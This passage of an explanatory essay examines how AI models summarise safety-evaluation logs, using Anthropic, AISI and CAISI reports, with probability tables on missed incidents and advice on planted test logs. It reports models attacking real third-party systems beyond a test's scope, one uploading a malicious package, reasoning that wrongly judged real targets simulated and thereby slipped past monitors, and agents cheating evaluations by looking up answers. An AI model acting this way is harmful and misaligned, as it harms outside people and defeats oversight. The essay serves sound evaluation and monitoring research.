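Anthropic also changed its mind about incidents it had already found. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards this belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

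People made that judgement, but automated monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they would have missed the most worrying of the incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A clinical trial report can also present its results favourably, but it usually separates them from the discussion. In a transcript, results and interpretation alternate from one message to the next.

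Reading the evidence apart from the explanation may help. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original's actions one at a time, without the earlier context. The fresh copies were much more likely than the original to recognize that a system was real. This fits the earlier evidence for checking each source separately before combining them, though it comes from a single incident.

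A summary can also lose the decisive passage of a long transcript. The runs in these incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. In the incident Anthropic found late, according to SecurityWeek, 87% of the model's reasoning treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise, and 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party. A summary that covered each point in proportion to its share of the text would leave out that 1%, although it shows that the model's reasoning had included the possibility.

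Conclusions drawn from so few runs can also change quickly. The July report cautiously noted that the newest of the three models was the only one to stop after realizing its target was real, which would fit a trend of newer models behaving better. Anthropic later restarted that run from different points, and the model continued its attack most of the time, so the apparent trend had depended partly on one lucky run.

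### Five serious logs among 1,000

In safety work, one serious event can matter more than thousands of uneventful runs, whereas a single misread trial may barely change a medical average.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 logs, of which five are serious. A model reads each log and keeps a serious one with probability 0.95. It then writes a summary that mentions each serious log it kept with probability 0.8. Both rates are invented. If the errors are independent, a serious log reaches the tester with probability 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, and the chance that all five do is:

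0.76⁵ = 0.25

On average, the summary includes 3.8 of the five serious incidents. The chance that it includes none is less than one in 1,000, so a reader will almost certainly learn that something serious happened but is much less likely to learn about all five incidents.

Most of the loss comes from the summary. Even if the model read every log perfectly, the chance of getting all five would rise only to 33%. If the tester received a list of every log the model flagged instead of a summary, the chance would rise to 77%. If the model also wrongly flagged 2% of the ordinary logs, the list would have about 25 entries, which a person could read in around four hours at ten minutes each.

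The realistic alternative is often a person in a hurry who reads a random sample. At ten minutes per log, 50 logs take a full working day. The table assumes that the person recognizes every serious log in the sample:

| Method | Average number of serious logs found | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads all logs and writes a summary | 3.8 | over 99.9% | 25% |
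| Model reads all logs and lists those it flagged | 4.75 | over 99.9% | 77% |
| Person reads 50 random logs | 0.25 | 23% | about 1 in 4 million |

A model that makes mistakes is still far better at finding rare events than a person who reads a sample of the logs without error. To have a 25% chance of finding all five, the person would have to read about 760 of the 1,000 logs, which would take more than three weeks. The person would do even worse at the frequency in Anthropic's July search, where a random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour.

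The comparison somewhat overstates how well the list works, because a tired person may overlook a serious log even when a model has flagged it. If the person recognized each flagged serious log with probability 0.9, the chance of finding all five with the list would fall from 77% to 46%.

Independence is again the weakest assumption. One of Anthropic's incidents consisted of four runs of the same exercise, all against the same company. If five serious logs are that similar, a model that misunderstands one will probably misunderstand them all. In the extreme case, the tester hears about all five with probability 76% and otherwise hears about none. The average is still 3.8, but the chance of hearing about none rises from less than 0.1% to 24%.

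### Measuring what a model misses

Dubois and colleagues recommend that people check some of the transcripts a scanner did not flag. This works for common behaviour but is inefficient for rare events. If the model overlooked one serious log, a person who read 50 of the roughly 975 unflagged logs would have about a 5% chance of finding it.

A better test is to plant serious logs and count how many reach the final summary. Dubois and colleagues suggest using artificial examples to check a scanner when real ones are too rare, and the same idea would work for the whole process. With 20 planted logs and the rates in the example, about 15 would reach the summary, so the tester would know it was incomplete. Confirming a high success rate takes more logs. Even if all 20 arrived, the true rate could be as low as about 86% at the usual 95% confidence level, and showing that it exceeds 95% would take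 59 successes out of 59. The planted logs also have to differ enough from one another, and they can't represent a kind of incident that nobody has thought of.

CAISI found it useful to start with model reviewers that reported too much, such as any use of internet search or any successful solution that differed from the intended one. People then read the reported cases and refined the rules. Giving the models the intended solutions made them significantly more reliable, because hacking exercises hide their flags in many places and an unusual route isn't necessarily cheating. These improvements mostly address false alarms, which people can see, but nothing comparable draws their attention to the cases the models missed.

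Dubois and colleagues advise splitting long transcripts into smaller pieces, since scanners have trouble with counts and details in long texts. But some behaviour is visible only in the whole transcript, such as an agent refusing at first and later doing the task. The open questions they list include how quickly a scanner's reliability falls as transcripts get longer, how many samples a check needs, and whether a scanner does worse when it has to look for several things at once.

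### Tests without an agreed protocol

People who analyse the logs of AI systems still have no standard approach like the one Cochrane's reviewers use, which is why Dubois and colleagues wrote their guide. Without a standard, two testers can read the same logs and honestly count different things.

Some of the confusion comes from ambiguous test rules. In one set of hacking exercises, CAISI told agents not to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw, but considered it reasonable for them to download the software's source code. Whether such a download counted as cheating depended on how strictly the reader interpreted the rule. When CAISI gave its models clarified rules, false alarms fell.

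Testers may also run the same test under different conditions without saying so. CAISI gave agents internet access in SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skills, while other testers did not. The test's documentation did not make clear which setup was preferred, and CAISI discovered the difference by reading transcripts that the other testers had published. A model that summarized only the published scores would have compared results obtained under different conditions.

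Combining incident counts is even riskier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Adding these runs to the July figures gives 15 out of 141,049, or about 0.01%. This rate is meaningless because the July total includes many runs with other models and exercises, and in most of them Claude may never have reached the internet. The 21% rate from AISI's test is a better guide to what this model does when it has internet access, though only for that kind of exercise.

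### Safety evaluations that share an origin

Several safety reports may agree because they depend on the same test. AISI's incident report of August 2026, Anthropic's assessment in October and an independent report published alongside it all concern the same 43 runs of one test. The later documents add analysis but no new runs. News stories about the reports only increase the number of sources a search finds.

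Separate incidents can share a cause. The four in Anthropic's September report involved four different models, but all occurred in exercises built by the same outside company, Irregular, where internet access had been left open by mistake and the models were told they had none. They therefore provide less evidence about how Claude behaves in other conditions than four incidents in unrelated tests would. Likewise, a lack of incidents elsewhere may show only that those environments had no open connection, not that the models would have behaved well with one.

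Different organizations also use the same tests. Anthropic began its hacking evaluations in February 2025 with Cybench, which Dubois et al. and CAISI have also used. CAISI found that its Cybench instructions didn't forbid agents from looking up flags or published solutions online. If several testers had given agents internet access and omitted the same rule, their scores would all be too high, and the agreement between them would make the error more convincing.

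Another example is AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will help with harmful tasks. Its error messages included the folder name "benchmark", which could reveal to a model that it was being tested. Dubois and colleagues credit the team behind Docent, another tool for analysing transcripts, with later discovering the flaw. Every evaluation that used the flawed version had the same weakness. As with clinical trials, the formula for dependent sources would give these evaluations much less weight than the same number of independent ones, but nobody has measured the correlation that the formula needs.

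The models that read the transcripts may be another shared source of error. Dubois and colleagues warn that judge models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models, and Anthropic had Claude review transcripts of Claude. Also using another company's model would be a sensible precaution, though strong judge models from different companies still make many of the same errors.

### How a summary can broaden a negative finding

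Negative findings in safety documents usually have a narrow scope. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 31, states that automated monitors found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of its sandbox, a sealed test environment, to reach systems it was not supposed to access. This finding covers recent internal evaluations of unreleased models inside the company's own sandbox tools. The monitors did find configuration errors that models had made use of, without compromising any outside systems.

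That finding is compatible with the false police tip and with the four incidents, which happened in an outside company's exercises and required no break-out because the connection was already open. But if a model shortened the finding to "no escapes found", a reader might think it contradicted the other reports or covered all of Anthropic's testing. The September statement that there were no other cases "of similar or worse severity" would change just as much if a summary dropped those five words. That report also excludes the AISI test, so anyone relying on it alone would miss one affected evaluation.

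Models stretch the findings of clinical trials in the same way, but the error is harder to notice here because a reader has nothing to look up when the finding is negative. A useful summary would state how many logs the search covered, which kinds it left out, whether a model read all of them or only those flagged by a first scan, and how many known or planted cases it found. A summary of Anthropic's September search, for example, would state that the search covered 481 million transcripts, that Claude read 9.2 million of them, and that the search found all four known incidents.
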